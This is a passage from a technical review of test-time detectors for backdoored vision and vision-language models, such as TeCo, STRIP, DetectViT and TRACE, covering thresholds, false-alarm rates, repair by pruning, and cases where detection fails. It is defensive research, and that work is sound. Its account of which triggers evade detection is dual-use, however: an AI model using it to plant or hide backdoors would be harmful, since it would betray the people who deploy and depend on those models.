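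The consistency score clearly fails on the faint trigger, although that test had only 100 trigger inputs. The division is less strict for patches, since the entropy variance score also detected many of them. On Drupe, which uses a patch but trains the encoder to hide it, nearly all the detections came from the entropy variance score, so a defender who expects patches should still compute both scores. Across five additional attacks, including Drupe, DetectViT detected 93% to 99% of trigger inputs, with false alarm rates from 0.6% to 7.1%.

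DetectViT relies only on the first half of the consistency principle, that a trigger controls the prediction. It looks for signs of that control directly instead of altering the image to test for it. This saves many model runs, but it assumes that the trigger works through attention and that, on clean images, the attention heads are equally focused and attend to different places. A clean photograph of one bright object on a blank background might draw every head to the same place, as a trigger patch does.

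### Changing the scene around detected objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A trigger can make the detector report a person who isn't there, overlook a car or give every object the wrong class. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) break these attacks down into two effects, objects appearing and objects vanishing. Their method, TRACE, checks for each effect separately.

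TRACE looks for triggers that make an object appear by faintly blending different background photographs into the picture, 30 in the recommended setting. Detectors rely partly on the scene, so a real car may get a different confidence against a road than against the sky. A trigger that the model classifies as a person gets nearly the same confidence against every background. TRACE computes the variance of each object's confidence over the backgrounds and takes the lowest variance in the picture, V_b. A low V_b suggests that the picture contains a trigger.

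Stop signs would cause false alarms because they all look alike and the model recognises them in almost any scene. TRACE therefore compares each detected object with a reference picture of its class and ignores objects that look similar enough to it.

When a trigger makes an object vanish, there is no box or confidence to measure, so TRACE pastes an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at random places in the picture across 50 rounds. On a clean picture, the model recognises the sign almost anywhere. If the picture contains such a trigger, the model's confidence in the sign drops near it. When the sign covers the trigger, that confidence recovers and the hidden object may reappear. TRACE combines the changes in confidence with any newly detected objects and computes the variance over the sampled positions, V_f. A high V_f is suspicious.

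The final score is

TRACE(x) = S(V_f) − S(V_b), where S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

V_b and V_f have different scales in this formula. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so V_b is at most 0.25 and S(V_b) stays between 0.50 and 0.56. V_f has no such limit because it also counts new detections, so it can easily outweigh V_b. The released code may rescale the two variances first, so anyone implementing TRACE would benefit from checking it.

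Zhang and colleagues describe the defender as receiving only the model's final decisions, but both variances require confidence scores, so a service that returns only boxes and class names isn't enough. The defender also needs background photographs, a reference picture for each class and an object that the model recognises reliably. Each picture checked requires about 80 extra runs of the model.

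TRACE was tested on 42 backdoored models, covering seven attacks on six combinations of dataset and detector. Its average AUROC for each combination was between 0.82 and 0.91. The next-best method, Detector Cleanse, averaged 0.63 to 0.66, although it assumes that the defender knows details of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues claim in the abstract that TRACE improves AUROC by 30% over the best existing defences, but in the body of the paper they give a figure of about 30% for F1. The reported averages support the AUROC claim if it means a relative gain rather than 30 percentage points. TRACE's AUROC was 0.19 to 0.26 higher than Detector Cleanse's, an increase of 30% to 40%.

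TRACE applies the original principle in both directions, looking for too much stability when the background changes and too little when a new object is added. It assumes that the confidence of ordinary objects depends on the scene and that a trigger that hides objects also affects objects pasted nearby. Its results were among the weakest, with AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85, on an attack whose trigger is two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a person and an umbrella. This trigger has no artificial pattern, and a small pasted sign may not cover enough of either object to disable it.

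## Setting the threshold and acting on a flagged image

The owner needs a threshold to turn a detector's scores into decisions. AUROC doesn't help in choosing one because it depends only on how the scores rank the images. If every score doubled, the AUROC would stay the same, but the threshold would also have to double to flag the same images.

TeCo's results on Tiny ImageNet show how much the threshold matters. With a convolutional network, its AUROC averaged 0.969 over seven attacks. Liu and colleagues also measured accuracy, the share of test pictures judged correctly, at several thresholds. Accuracy was 65% with a fixed threshold of 1 and 96% with a threshold calculated from clean images. About half of the test pictures carried a trigger, so a detector that flagged nothing would have scored about 50%.

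### What FAR and FRR mean in each paper

The STRIP and TeCo papers both report a FAR and an FRR, but with opposite meanings. In the STRIP paper, FAR (false acceptance rate) is the share of trigger images that pass as clean, whereas in the TeCo paper it is the share of clean images that the detector flags.

| Quantity | Name in the STRIP paper | Name in the TeCo paper |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | FRR | FAR |
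| Share of trigger inputs missed | FAR | FRR |
| Detection rate | 1 − FAR | BDR, or 1 − FRR |

Liu and colleagues don't define their two rates, but their accuracy figures confirm this reading. For example, when they applied a threshold tuned on the BadNets patch to the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, they got a FAR of 10.17%, an FRR of 0.29% and an accuracy of 94.51%. With 10,000 clean images and 9,000 trigger inputs, that accuracy is correct only if the FAR applies to the clean images.

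TeCo had a detection rate of 99.7% and a false alarm rate of 10.2% in this test. A reader who applied STRIP's definitions would wrongly conclude that TeCo missed about a tenth of the attacks and almost never raised a false alarm. For the square trigger on MNIST, STRIP's FRR of 1% and FAR of 1.85% mean a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 98.15%.

### STRIP: choosing the false alarm rate first

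Gao and colleagues let the owner decide how many false alarms are acceptable, then work out the threshold from clean images:

1. Score a set of clean images on the deployed model.
2. Compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the scores.
3. Assume that the scores follow a normal distribution, and set the threshold at the point that has the chosen share of the distribution below it. This is m − 2.05s for 2% and m − 2.33s for 1%.

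For the small patch on CIFAR-10, the mean was 0.97 bits and the standard deviation 0.30. The formula gives a threshold of 0.27 for a 1% false alarm rate, close to the published 0.28.

An owner who worries more about attacks than false alarms can choose a higher false alarm rate. With the square trigger on MNIST, raising that rate from 1% to 3% cut the share of trigger inputs missed from 1.85% to 0.75%.

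The assumption of a normal distribution can fail, especially at very low false alarm rates. Gao and colleagues note that a rate of 0.05% for the square trigger on MNIST gives a negative threshold. Entropy can't be negative, so STRIP would never flag anything. An owner can test the assumption by scoring a second set of clean images and counting how many fall below the threshold.

Gao and colleagues also insist on a separate threshold for each model. At a 1% false alarm rate, their thresholds ranged from 0.0235 on MNIST to 0.38 on CIFAR-10. If an owner used the CIFAR-10 value on MNIST, STRIP would flag about 99% of clean digits, assuming the digits' scores are roughly normally distributed.

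### TeCo: a fixed value or the mean of a few clean scores

Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1 for owners with no clean data, and the mean TeCo score of the clean images for owners who have some. They tested the mean with 1, 10 and 50 images. The table shows the results for convolutional networks, averaged over attacks.

| Dataset | AUROC | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Accuracy with the mean of 50 clean scores |
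|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.918 | 0.852 | 0.808 |
| GTSRB | 0.940 | 0.924 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.920 | 0.774 | 0.882 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.969 | 0.650 | 0.962 |
| 200-class ImageNet subset | 0.966 | 0.761 | 0.977 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.792 | 0.905 |

The networks based on vision transformers gave similar averages, 0.787 for the fixed value and 0.889 for the mean of 50 scores. Across both types of network and all three sample sizes, the mean rule averaged between 0.86 and 0.91.

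The fixed value did worst on the two datasets where TeCo ranked the images best. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 0.79 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.65 at a threshold of 1. Raising the threshold can't add false alarms, so the drop must come from missed attacks. Its size implies that TeCo missed more than a quarter of the trigger inputs. On GTSRB, the same change raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.92 by removing false alarms.

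The mean of the clean scores works as a threshold because many clean pictures score exactly 0 and a minority score much higher. If the scores were spread evenly around their mean, the rule would flag half of all clean pictures. A threshold of 0, which flags any picture with a score above 0, reached an accuracy of 0.81 on CIFAR-100 with a convolutional network. That is possible only if at least 62% of the clean pictures scored 0. Setting the threshold from a single clean image is therefore risky, since its score may well be 0.

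Some of these accuracies need checking. The figures for convolutional networks on Tiny ImageNet and the ImageNet subset are identical to four decimal places for 1, 10 and 50 images, although different samples would normally give slightly different thresholds. On the ImageNet subset, an accuracy of 0.977 implies an average F1 of at least 0.97, but the best F1 that Liu and colleagues report for this network averages 0.965. The threshold experiment may have covered fewer attacks.

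A third option is to tune the threshold on a known attack. Liu and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch and used the resulting threshold on six other attacks. The average detection rate was 95.0% and the average false alarm rate was 15.1%. But to tune the threshold this way, the owner would need a backdoored model for the same task. Gao and colleagues make a similar objection to Neural Cleanse, which uses reference models to set its threshold. Someone able to train such models could probably have trained the classifier themselves.

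### Does TeCo need clean data?

Liu and colleagues say that TeCo needs no extra data. They defend this claim by pointing out, correctly, that TeCo computes its score without clean images, unlike STRIP and the frequency detector.

They also argue that owners can set the threshold to 1 and get results similar to those of an estimated threshold. They contrast this with Beatrix, a detector that uses a model's internal features, whose best threshold is about 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on GTSRB. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the fixed threshold did slightly better than the mean rule, but on Tiny ImageNet it lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points.

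The threshold of 1 is also based only on the test results. Liu and colleagues call it an easy choice because a standard deviation can't be negative, but that would justify any positive number. They tried 0, 0.5 and 1, and 1 had the best average by less than 0.01. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, 0.5 was better with both types of network, but an owner without data couldn't know this. TeCo can rank images without clean data, but it needs some to make reliable decisions.

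### DetectViT: three standard deviations above the mean

Huang and colleagues set the threshold for each of DetectViT's two scores at the mean of the calibration scores plus three standard deviations. They say this keeps the false alarm rate below 0.15%. Only 0.135% of a normal distribution lies above that point, but DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold, so the rate could reach 0.27% even if both scores were normally distributed.

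The measured rates were mostly much higher. The table's second column shows the default setting, 128 nature photographs from the iNaturalist collection, and the third shows the range over seven image collections of the same size.

| Attack | False alarms, default calibration | Range over seven collections | Clean test scores over 3 standard deviations from their own mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 1.58% | 1.58% to 9.39% | 0.21% |
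| TrojViT | 5.94% | 3.66% to 13.73% | 0.91% |
| BadCLIP | 0.17% | 0.17% to 8.52% | 0.39% |
| BadVision | 3.00% | 0.16% to 5.84% | 0.32% |

The last column comes from a check of whether clean scores are close to normal, which they mostly are. It covers one of the two scores for each attack and counts deviations in both directions. If the thresholds had matched the clean test pictures, that score would have caused false alarms on fewer than 1% of them. Most of the excess false alarms therefore come from calibrating on one kind of picture and screening another. With only 64 food photographs, the false alarm rate for TrojViT rose to 20.33%.

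Huang and colleagues' conclusion that owners can choose freely from public image collections is fair for detection, though not always for false alarms. The detection rate stayed at 89% or higher with every collection of 128 images, but for BadCLIP, switching from nature to food photographs multiplied the false alarms by 50. An owner can't tell which collection will work well without scoring some clean pictures from the actual task, and those pictures would make a better calibration set.

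Huang and colleagues also tried setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the calibration scores, without assuming a normal distribution, but the false alarm rate still ranged from 0.52% to 6.32%.

### How many clean images a 1% limit needs

A quantile rule sets the threshold at a chosen rank among the scores of clean calibration images. It can limit false alarms without assuming any particular distribution, but the calibration images must come from the same source as the clean images the detector will screen.

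If the owner scores n clean images and flags any later image that scores higher than all of them, a new clean image has at most a 1/(n + 1) chance of being flagged, because it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. Keeping this chance to 1% therefore requires at least 99 clean images. For STRIP, where low scores are suspicious, the owner would flag images that score lower than all the clean ones.

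A limit of 0.1% needs 999 images. The 0.15% that Huang and colleagues aim for needs 666, about five times their default. With 50 images, the largest sample in the TeCo experiment, the lowest possible limit is about 2%.

The 1% limit is an average over the calibration sets the owner might have drawn. With 99 images, the actual false alarm rate has a 13.5% chance of being above 2%. With 999 images, the owner can use the tenth-highest score as the threshold, which gives the same average but reduces that chance to about 0.5%. The larger set is also safer if it accidentally includes a trigger input. Among 99 images, one trigger input with a very high score would set the threshold by itself and let similar attacks through.

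The rule limits only false alarms. If a few clean pictures score as high as typical trigger inputs, the threshold will be high and the detector may miss most attacks.

### Most flags are wrong when attacks are rare

Suppose a service screens 100,000 images, 100 of which carry a trigger, using a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate. The detector flags 95 trigger images and 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,085 flags are correct.

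| False alarm rate | Correct flags | All flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 10,085 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 1,094 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 195 | 49% |

Improving the detection rate barely changes these shares, because even perfect detection would add only five correct flags. The false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of pictures with triggers for half of the flags to be correct.

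Test sets can hide this problem. On TeCo's CIFAR-10 test set, where nearly half the pictures carry a trigger, the same detector would flag 8,550 trigger inputs and 1,000 clean pictures, so 90% of its flags would be correct. Accuracy, on the other hand, can understate the detector's value. In the service with 100 attacks, the detector would be only 90% accurate, while flagging nothing would be 99.9% accurate but would miss every attack.

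In DetectViT's test sets, 5% of inputs contain triggers, which is closer to realistic use but still favors the detector. On BadCLIP, about 97% of its flags were correct. With one attack per thousand pictures and the same detection and false-positive rates, that share would be 37%. This is still far better than TeCo would do, since it flagged 39.5% of clean pictures when Huang and colleagues ran it on the same model, despite an AUROC of 0.89.

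An owner can reduce false alarms by running a second detector on the flagged pictures. If the second detector also had a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 10%, and its errors were independent of the first's, 1,089 flags would remain, and about 90 of them would be correct. Two detectors that both alter the picture will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

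### Screening a model without a backdoor

On the GTSRB model without a backdoor, TeCo flagged about 55% of clean pictures. At that rate, a service screening 100,000 clean pictures would get about 55,000 false alarms and stop no attacks.

Liu and colleagues advise a separate check for a backdoor before screening, but they also suggest that TeCo itself could do this check. The owner would run it on a batch of clean pictures, and a very high false alarm rate would suggest that the model is clean. But a poorly chosen threshold could also cause a high false alarm rate, so the owner would need a suitable threshold from a backdoored model for the same task.

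The 55% figure comes from thresholds set on backdoored models. An owner who runs clean images through the deployed model and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them will get about 1% false alarms, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Rejecting the picture or asking a person

Rejecting flagged pictures stops detected attacks immediately, but it also rejects some users' clean pictures, 9,990 of them in the example with a 10% false alarm rate. This may be acceptable if a user can take another photograph. It makes less sense in a vehicle, which still has to respond to the road sign, so the owner would need a fallback such as a second model from another supplier.

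Human review avoids most wrongful rejections but takes time. At 30 seconds per picture, reviewing 10,085 flags would take 84 hours and catch at most 95 attacks. That is about 106 reviews per attack caught, so review is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than 106 times as much as a review. At a false alarm rate of 1%, catching the same 95 attacks would take about nine hours of review.

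Reviewers can check whether the label matches the picture without having to spot the trigger, which may be invisible. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit, for example, is an obvious error. Some of the errors they find will be ordinary classifier mistakes, which are also worth correcting. Review works less well when the classes are hard for people to tell apart or the decision can't wait.

### Using flagged pictures to repair the model

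Rejection and review leave the backdoor in place. Guan and colleagues instead use suspicious pictures to find the neurons responsible for the backdoor and remove them. Their method, TTBD, needs access to the weights but no clean or labelled data. It works on a batch of 100 incoming pictures, of which 10 carried a trigger in the main tests:

1. Rank the pictures by how suspicious they are, and select the top 10 with TeCo or the top 6 with DDP, a detector designed for this purpose.
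2. Treat the model's original predictions as the correct labels, since the true ones are unknown.
3. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the predictions on the selected pictures, which approximates its contribution to the attack.
4. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to accuracy on the whole batch.
5. Remove neurons that contribute a lot to the attack but little to accuracy.

The method doesn't need a threshold because it selects a fixed number of images from the top of the ranking. But it assumes that the batch contains enough trigger images to fill most of those places.

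DDP ("detection during pruning") tests each image by temporarily removing neurons that the image activates strongly but that matter little to the batch as a whole, then counting how many predictions in the batch change. A trigger image strongly activates the backdoor's neurons, so removing them also changes the predictions for other trigger images. A clean image doesn't activate those neurons, so testing it should change fewer predictions.

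For steps 3 and 4, Guan and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. They remove neurons in a random order and record how much performance changes with each removal, then average over about 40 orders. If removing a neuron lowers the attack success rate by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in three orders, its value is 0.4. For accuracy, they average the absolute changes. Otherwise, a neuron whose removal raised accuracy by 0.05 in one order and lowered it by 0.05 in another would seem not to matter.

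The table shows the attack success rate, with the model's accuracy on clean pictures in brackets, averaged over six or seven attacks.

| Network and dataset | Before repair | Repair with TeCo | Repair with DDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 88.2% (92.3%) | 1.6% (89.4%) | 2.3% (89.7%) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% (54.3%) | 2.1% (51.0%) | 2.1% (50.1%) |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 85.4% (89.9%) | 65.6% (87.5%) | 2.6% (87.6%) |

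On ResNet-18, repair using either detector nearly eliminated the backdoor but lowered accuracy by about three or four percentage points. An earlier pruning method that used 5% of the clean training data left an average attack success rate of 12.7% on CIFAR-10. On VGG19, TeCo's AUROC was about 0.5, so it selected images almost at random and the repair failed against most attacks.

Guan and colleagues also tried selecting pictures at random on ResNet-18. The attack success rate stayed at 65.2% on average, and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. An owner who repairs a model using mostly false alarms could therefore damage it and leave the backdoor working.

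Rare attacks make this more likely. When only 1% of pictures carried a trigger, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and used TeCo and DDP together. The repair lowered the attack success rate to 5.7%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 84.5%. They didn't test lower rates. If one picture in a thousand carried a trigger, about 90% of batches of 100 would contain none, and an owner would need around 10,000 pictures to collect ten with triggers.

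In that situation, human reviewers could first pick out the flagged pictures whose labels are clearly wrong, and the owner would use those for the repair. If the backdoor has a single target, the best candidates would be pictures that all have the same wrong label. The owner should keep some of the pictures out of the repair, then use them with clean pictures to check that the attack no longer works and the model is still accurate.

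## Triggers, models and tasks on which detection fails

Changing the threshold helps only if trigger images and clean images get different scores. STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo have each had an AUROC near or well below 0.5 on some models, where moving the threshold mostly trades missed attacks for false alarms.

### Target labels that depend on the object

Most published tests use a backdoor with one target label. In an all-to-all attack, the wrong label depends on the true class (a trigger might turn class y into class y + 3), so the model has to recognise the object as well as the trigger. Liu and colleagues trained all-to-all versions of their seven attacks, but only on the GTSRB traffic signs and with one convolutional network, because all-to-all backdoors were unreliable on their other datasets. The attacks succeeded 86% to 99% of the time.

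| Detector | Average AUROC, one target | Average AUROC, all-to-all | Standard deviation across all-to-all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 0.940 | 0.775 | 0.031 |
| STRIP | 0.690 | 0.393 | 0.100 |
| Frequency detector | 0.784 | 0.791 | 0.224 |

At its best threshold, TeCo classified about 79% of the images correctly. STRIP classified 50% correctly, no better than flagging nothing. The paper reports these figures as F1 scores, but they are treated here as accuracy because the two values are identical in the tables that list both.

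In an attack with a single target label, an intact trigger produces that label even when fog makes a speed-limit sign unreadable. In an all-to-all attack, the label also depends on how the model classifies the sign itself. If fog makes the sign look like a stop sign, an intact trigger produces the label three places after "stop", and TeCo records a change. The labels of trigger images therefore change at about the same corruption severity as those of clean images, except under corruptions that break the trigger earlier.

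In the earlier invented example of TeCo, the trigger input scored 2.21 because its label changed at severity 1 under four corruptions and did not change under the other eleven. In an all-to-all attack, those eleven would change the label at severity 3 or 4, about the same severity at which they change a clean picture's label. The score would then drop to 1.12, barely above the 1.02 that a dim clean photograph could get.

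STRIP does even worse when the trigger adds 1 to the label. It needs the trigger to override whatever the overlay adds, but here the wrong label depends on which of the two blended objects the model recognizes. That alone would bring the AUROC down to about 0.5, and it may fall further because the trigger adds uncertainty of its own. Suppose the model gives 3 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each on a clean blend, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If the trigger works only half the time on such blends, the model might give 3, 4, 8 and 9 a probability of 0.25 each, which is 2 bits and would make the triggered image look safer than the clean one.

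The frequency detector never runs the classifier, so the attack's rule for choosing the wrong label doesn't affect it. Its weakness is variation between triggers. Liu and colleagues did not test SCALE-UP on all-to-all attacks, but its brightening also hides the object, so a similar loss is likely.

### The same attack on different networks

TeCo's averages are high, but its AUROC was below 0.85 on four of the 68 single-target models that Liu and colleagues tested. All four models used images of 32 by 32 pixels. The lowest AUROC was 0.682, for the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with attention. STRIP reached 0.736 on the same model, and the frequency detector reached 0.989. TeCo scored 0.978 for the same kind of attack with a Swin Transformer on the 200-class ImageNet subset.

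The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, so a weak backdoor doesn't explain TeCo's low score on MobileViT with CIFAR-10. Neither the network nor the dataset explains it alone, because TeCo scored 0.914 on MobileViT with traffic signs and 0.911 on a convolutional network with CIFAR-10 against the same patch attack. The paper gives one result for each combination, so it's unclear whether the low score comes from combining MobileViT with CIFAR-10 or from chance in this training run.

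TeCo fails more generally on VGG networks, where its AUROC was about 0.5. Guan and colleagues don't give figures for each attack, but their repair experiment suggests that some were easier to detect than others. On VGG19, the repair lowered WaNet's attack success rate from 85.6% to 1.4% and the Input-aware attack's from 71.8% to 20.3%. The other five attacks still succeeded at least 83% of the time. IBD-PSC can't replace TeCo on this VGG19, which has no batch-normalisation layers to amplify.

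The repairs are also indirect evidence about lightly poisoned models, which Liu and colleagues did not test. Guan and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images for six of their seven attacks on a ResNet-18. When they used TeCo to choose the pictures for the repair, the success rates of all six attacks fell to 3% or less. When they chose the pictures at random, four of the six still succeeded more than 80% of the time. TeCo must therefore have ranked trigger inputs near the top for at least those four, so it doesn't need 10% of the training images to be poisoned.

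### Repeat tests on convolutional networks

Hou and colleagues tested STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo as baselines for their own detector, IBD-PSC, using each baseline's official code and default settings on a ResNet-18. They had a reason to favor IBD-PSC, but one of them, Yiming Li, also co-wrote SCALE-UP, so a careless test of SCALE-UP is less likely. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

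| Attack | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | SCALE-UP, CIFAR-10 | TeCo, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, ImageNet subset | SCALE-UP, ImageNet subset | TeCo, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.840 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| Blended | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.799 | 0.531 | 0.958 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.884 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 0.618 | 0.932 | 0.926 |
| Input-aware | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.528 | 0.322 | 0.927 |
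| WaNet | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.923 | 0.563 | 0.563 | 0.903 |
| SSBA | 0.364 | 0.942 | 0.901 | 0.768 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| Rotation | 0.449 | 0.959 | 0.914 | 0.554 | 0.967 | 0.690 |

PhysicalBA trains the backdoor on spatially transformed trigger images so it also works in physical settings. On GTSRB, TeCo's AUROC for the same seven attacks ranged from 0.829 to 0.955.

The paper gives SCALE-UP's average on CIFAR-10 as 0.731, but the seven figures in the table average 0.874. It also gives STRIP exactly the same AUROC and F1 as SCALE-UP for WaNet on the ImageNet subset, which may be a copying error.

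The largest difference from the TeCo paper's results is for the blended trigger on CIFAR-10, where Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.935 on a close relative of ResNet-18 and Hou and colleagues measured 0.675. Hou and colleagues probably didn't run the baseline badly, because they got a better result than Liu and colleagues on the patch trigger, 0.998 against 0.911. The strength of the blend or some other training detail could explain the difference. An owner can't rely on a published AUROC to be accurate to within 0.2, even for the same attack, dataset and type of network.

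Noise, fog and compression don't undo a rotation, so the rotation trigger may survive every corruption and get TeCo's lowest possible score. SCALE-UP doesn't undo the rotation either, but it treats a label that stays the same as suspicious. This difference fits the results on the ImageNet subset, where SCALE-UP scored 0.967 and TeCo 0.690, but it doesn't explain TeCo's 0.914 on CIFAR-10.

Running both detectors would cover more attacks than running either alone. For every attack on the ImageNet subset, at least one detector scored 0.90 or higher. The blended trigger on CIFAR-10 would still be a problem, since neither detector reached 0.70 on it.

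### Attacks on vision transformers

Huang and colleagues tested TeCo and SCALE-UP against eight attacks on image-classifying vision transformers. BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP use patches optimised for the model. BadEncoder and DRUPE plant the backdoor in an encoder before anyone trains a classifier on it. The label-consistent attack keeps the correct labels on its poisoned training images. Of the remaining two attacks, one uses a low-frequency pattern and the other an optimised blended pattern.

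| Attack | TeCo AUROC | TeCo detection / false alarms | SCALE-UP AUROC | SCALE-UP detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 0.63 | 78% / 62% | 0.81 | 89% / 31% |
| TrojViT | 0.51 | 55% / 52% | 0.74 | 85% / 42% |
| BadCLIP | 0.89 | 99% / 40% | 0.66 | 92% / 65% |
| BadEncoder | 0.37 | 55% / 62% | 0.79 | 63% / 10% |
| DRUPE | 0.35 | 48% / 66% | 0.72 | 47% / 7% |
| Low-frequency | 0.52 | 100% / 62% | 0.95 | 100% / 11% |
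| Label-consistent | 0.57 | 67% / 57% | 0.88 | 84% / 13% |
| Optimised blend | 0.42 | 12% / 30% | 0.91 | 95% / 17% |

TeCo's eight AUROCs average 0.53, and SCALE-UP's average 0.81. On BadEncoder, DRUPE and the optimised blend, TeCo flagged a larger share of clean images than of trigger images.

At these false alarm rates, TeCo's flags carry little information. The BadViT test set had 458 trigger inputs and 8,686 clean images. TeCo flagged about 357 trigger inputs and 5,373 clean images, so 6.2% of its flags were correct. Random flags would have been correct 5.0% of the time.

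A different threshold could help TeCo on BadCLIP, where its AUROC was 0.89, but not on the low-frequency trigger. There, TeCo flagged nearly all the trigger inputs, but an AUROC of 0.52 is possible only if about three quarters of the wrongly flagged clean pictures scored even higher. Raising the threshold would miss many trigger inputs before it eliminated most of the false alarms.

### Why TeCo did so badly on these models

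The difference from TeCo's original results is largest for the low-frequency attack. On Tiny ImageNet, Liu and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.982 on two networks, while Huang and colleagues got 0.52 on a vision transformer. Both groups used the BackdoorBench benchmark for the attack.

Several simple explanations don't fit:

- Transformers in general aren't the problem, because TeCo scored at least 0.978 on all six Swin Transformer models in its original tests.
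- Low accuracy on clean pictures isn't enough to break it. TeCo reached 0.979 on a Tiny ImageNet model that classified only 48% of clean pictures correctly.
- The backdoors weren't weak. BadViT, TrojViT and BadCLIP succeeded on practically every trigger input.
- Triggers designed to capture attention can't be the whole cause, since TeCo also failed on the low-frequency and label-consistent attacks, which were not designed for transformers.

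The type of transformer may matter. Huang and colleagues tested networks that compute attention over the whole image. Liu and colleagues tested TeCo on Swin, which computes attention within small windows, and MobileViT, which includes convolutions, but not on a plain vision transformer.

The set-up of the baselines is another possible cause. Huang and colleagues, who developed the best-performing method, DetectViT, do not explain how they set the thresholds for TeCo and SCALE-UP. Those thresholds affect the detection and false alarm rates but not the AUROC. They also enlarged the Tiny ImageNet images from 64 to 224 pixels a side but do not say whether they applied TeCo's corruptions before or after. The order could affect the AUROC, because a blur that is mild on a large image can make a small one unrecognizable.

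SCALE-UP's results are less surprising, since its AUROC also varied widely in earlier tests. Until another group repeats the comparison, there is good reason to doubt that TeCo works on plain vision transformers, but not enough evidence to rule it out. Huang and colleagues did not test STRIP, so its performance on these attacks is unknown.

### Backdoors that embedding checks miss

Checking embeddings instead of labels can fail when the backdoor is in the classification head, the final part of the network that turns an embedding into a label. TrojViT changes weights there and leaves the encoder unchanged. Huang and colleagues found that BackdoorIDS, which gradually masks an image and clusters the resulting embeddings, detected only 5.0% of TrojViT's trigger inputs and wrongly flagged 10.8% of clean images.

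Huang and colleagues also tested DeDe, which uses a separately trained decoder to look for unusual embeddings. It detected 50.2% of the TrojViT inputs with 25.8% false alarms. They attribute both failures to poisoned embeddings being indistinguishable from clean ones. DeDe's AUROC of 0.72 suggests some difference remained, perhaps because TrojViT's patches are visible and would affect any encoder's embeddings.

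Their explanation fits the low-frequency attack even less well. DeDe and BackdoorIDS detected none of its trigger inputs, which Huang and colleagues again take as a sign that the embeddings look clean. But indistinguishable embeddings would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and DeDe's was 0.00, which means that practically every trigger input got a less suspicious score than every clean picture. The embeddings separated the two groups almost perfectly, but DeDe ranked the groups in the wrong order.

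Checks that use the final label cover both the encoder and the head, because both affect the label. Such checks might therefore detect TrojViT, but TeCo's AUROC against it is 0.51, which is close to chance. An owner who trains a new head on a downloaded encoder has less reason to worry about this kind of attack than one who downloads the complete classifier.

### Captions, boxes and pixel masks

The BadVision attack makes LLaVA-1.5 describe a plane that isn't in the picture. Huang and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the caption mentioned a plane. They could not run TeCo or SCALE-UP on it because captions don't come from a fixed list of labels.

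Comparing captions word for word wouldn't work, because "a dog on a lawn" and "a brown dog lying in the grass" are different strings with much the same meaning. Some language models also vary their wording when given the same picture twice. A defender could ask a fixed question, such as whether the picture contains a plane, and treat yes and no as labels, but would need to know what the attacker wants the caption to mention. The defender could instead measure how similar the captions are in meaning, but this needs a second model and a new threshold.

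Using embeddings avoids the wording problem but may miss the attack. DeDe detected 7% of BadVision's trigger inputs while flagging 30% of clean pictures.

Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences for whole-image classification don't automatically work on object detectors or on segmentation models, which label every pixel. A slight blur can shift the predicted edge of a road by a few pixels and change hundreds of labels in a clean picture. An attacker may also want to remove only one pedestrian from the output, and a score averaged over the whole picture could hide that change. TRACE deals with object detectors by measuring appearing and vanishing objects separately. Detection methods for segmentation models would need a similar redesign.

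### Natural features as triggers

A trigger can be a natural feature instead of an artificial pattern. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DetectViT can't defend against attacks triggered by natural features that differ from the model's usual data, and they believe other test-time detectors can't either. They report no test of this limitation.

Suppose an attacker poisons a wildlife classifier so that it labels any animal on snowy ground a "wolf". The picture has no added patch or noise for a corruption to break, and snow covers much of it, so corruptions may degrade the snow at about the same rate as the animal. TeCo would then find that the label changes at similar severities across the corruptions, and would not flag the picture. SCALE-UP might flag it, but would probably flag many clean snow scenes too, because brightening doesn't change white pixels.

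Such a backdoor is also hard to tell apart from an ordinary mistake. A model trained on photographs in which wolves usually stand in snow could learn the same rule without an attacker. The owner needs to fix the error either way, and could find it by comparing error rates across kinds of scene, if they thought to compare snow with grass.

### Pictures that arrive damaged

Consistency checks assume that the incoming image is in reasonable condition before the detector alters it. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured false alarms separately for images that arrive noisy or blurred. Liu and colleagues' experiment with corrupted training images is a different case because it changes the model. Guo and colleagues added a little random noise to copies of SCALE-UP's test images, but this is milder than the damage from a cheap camera at night.

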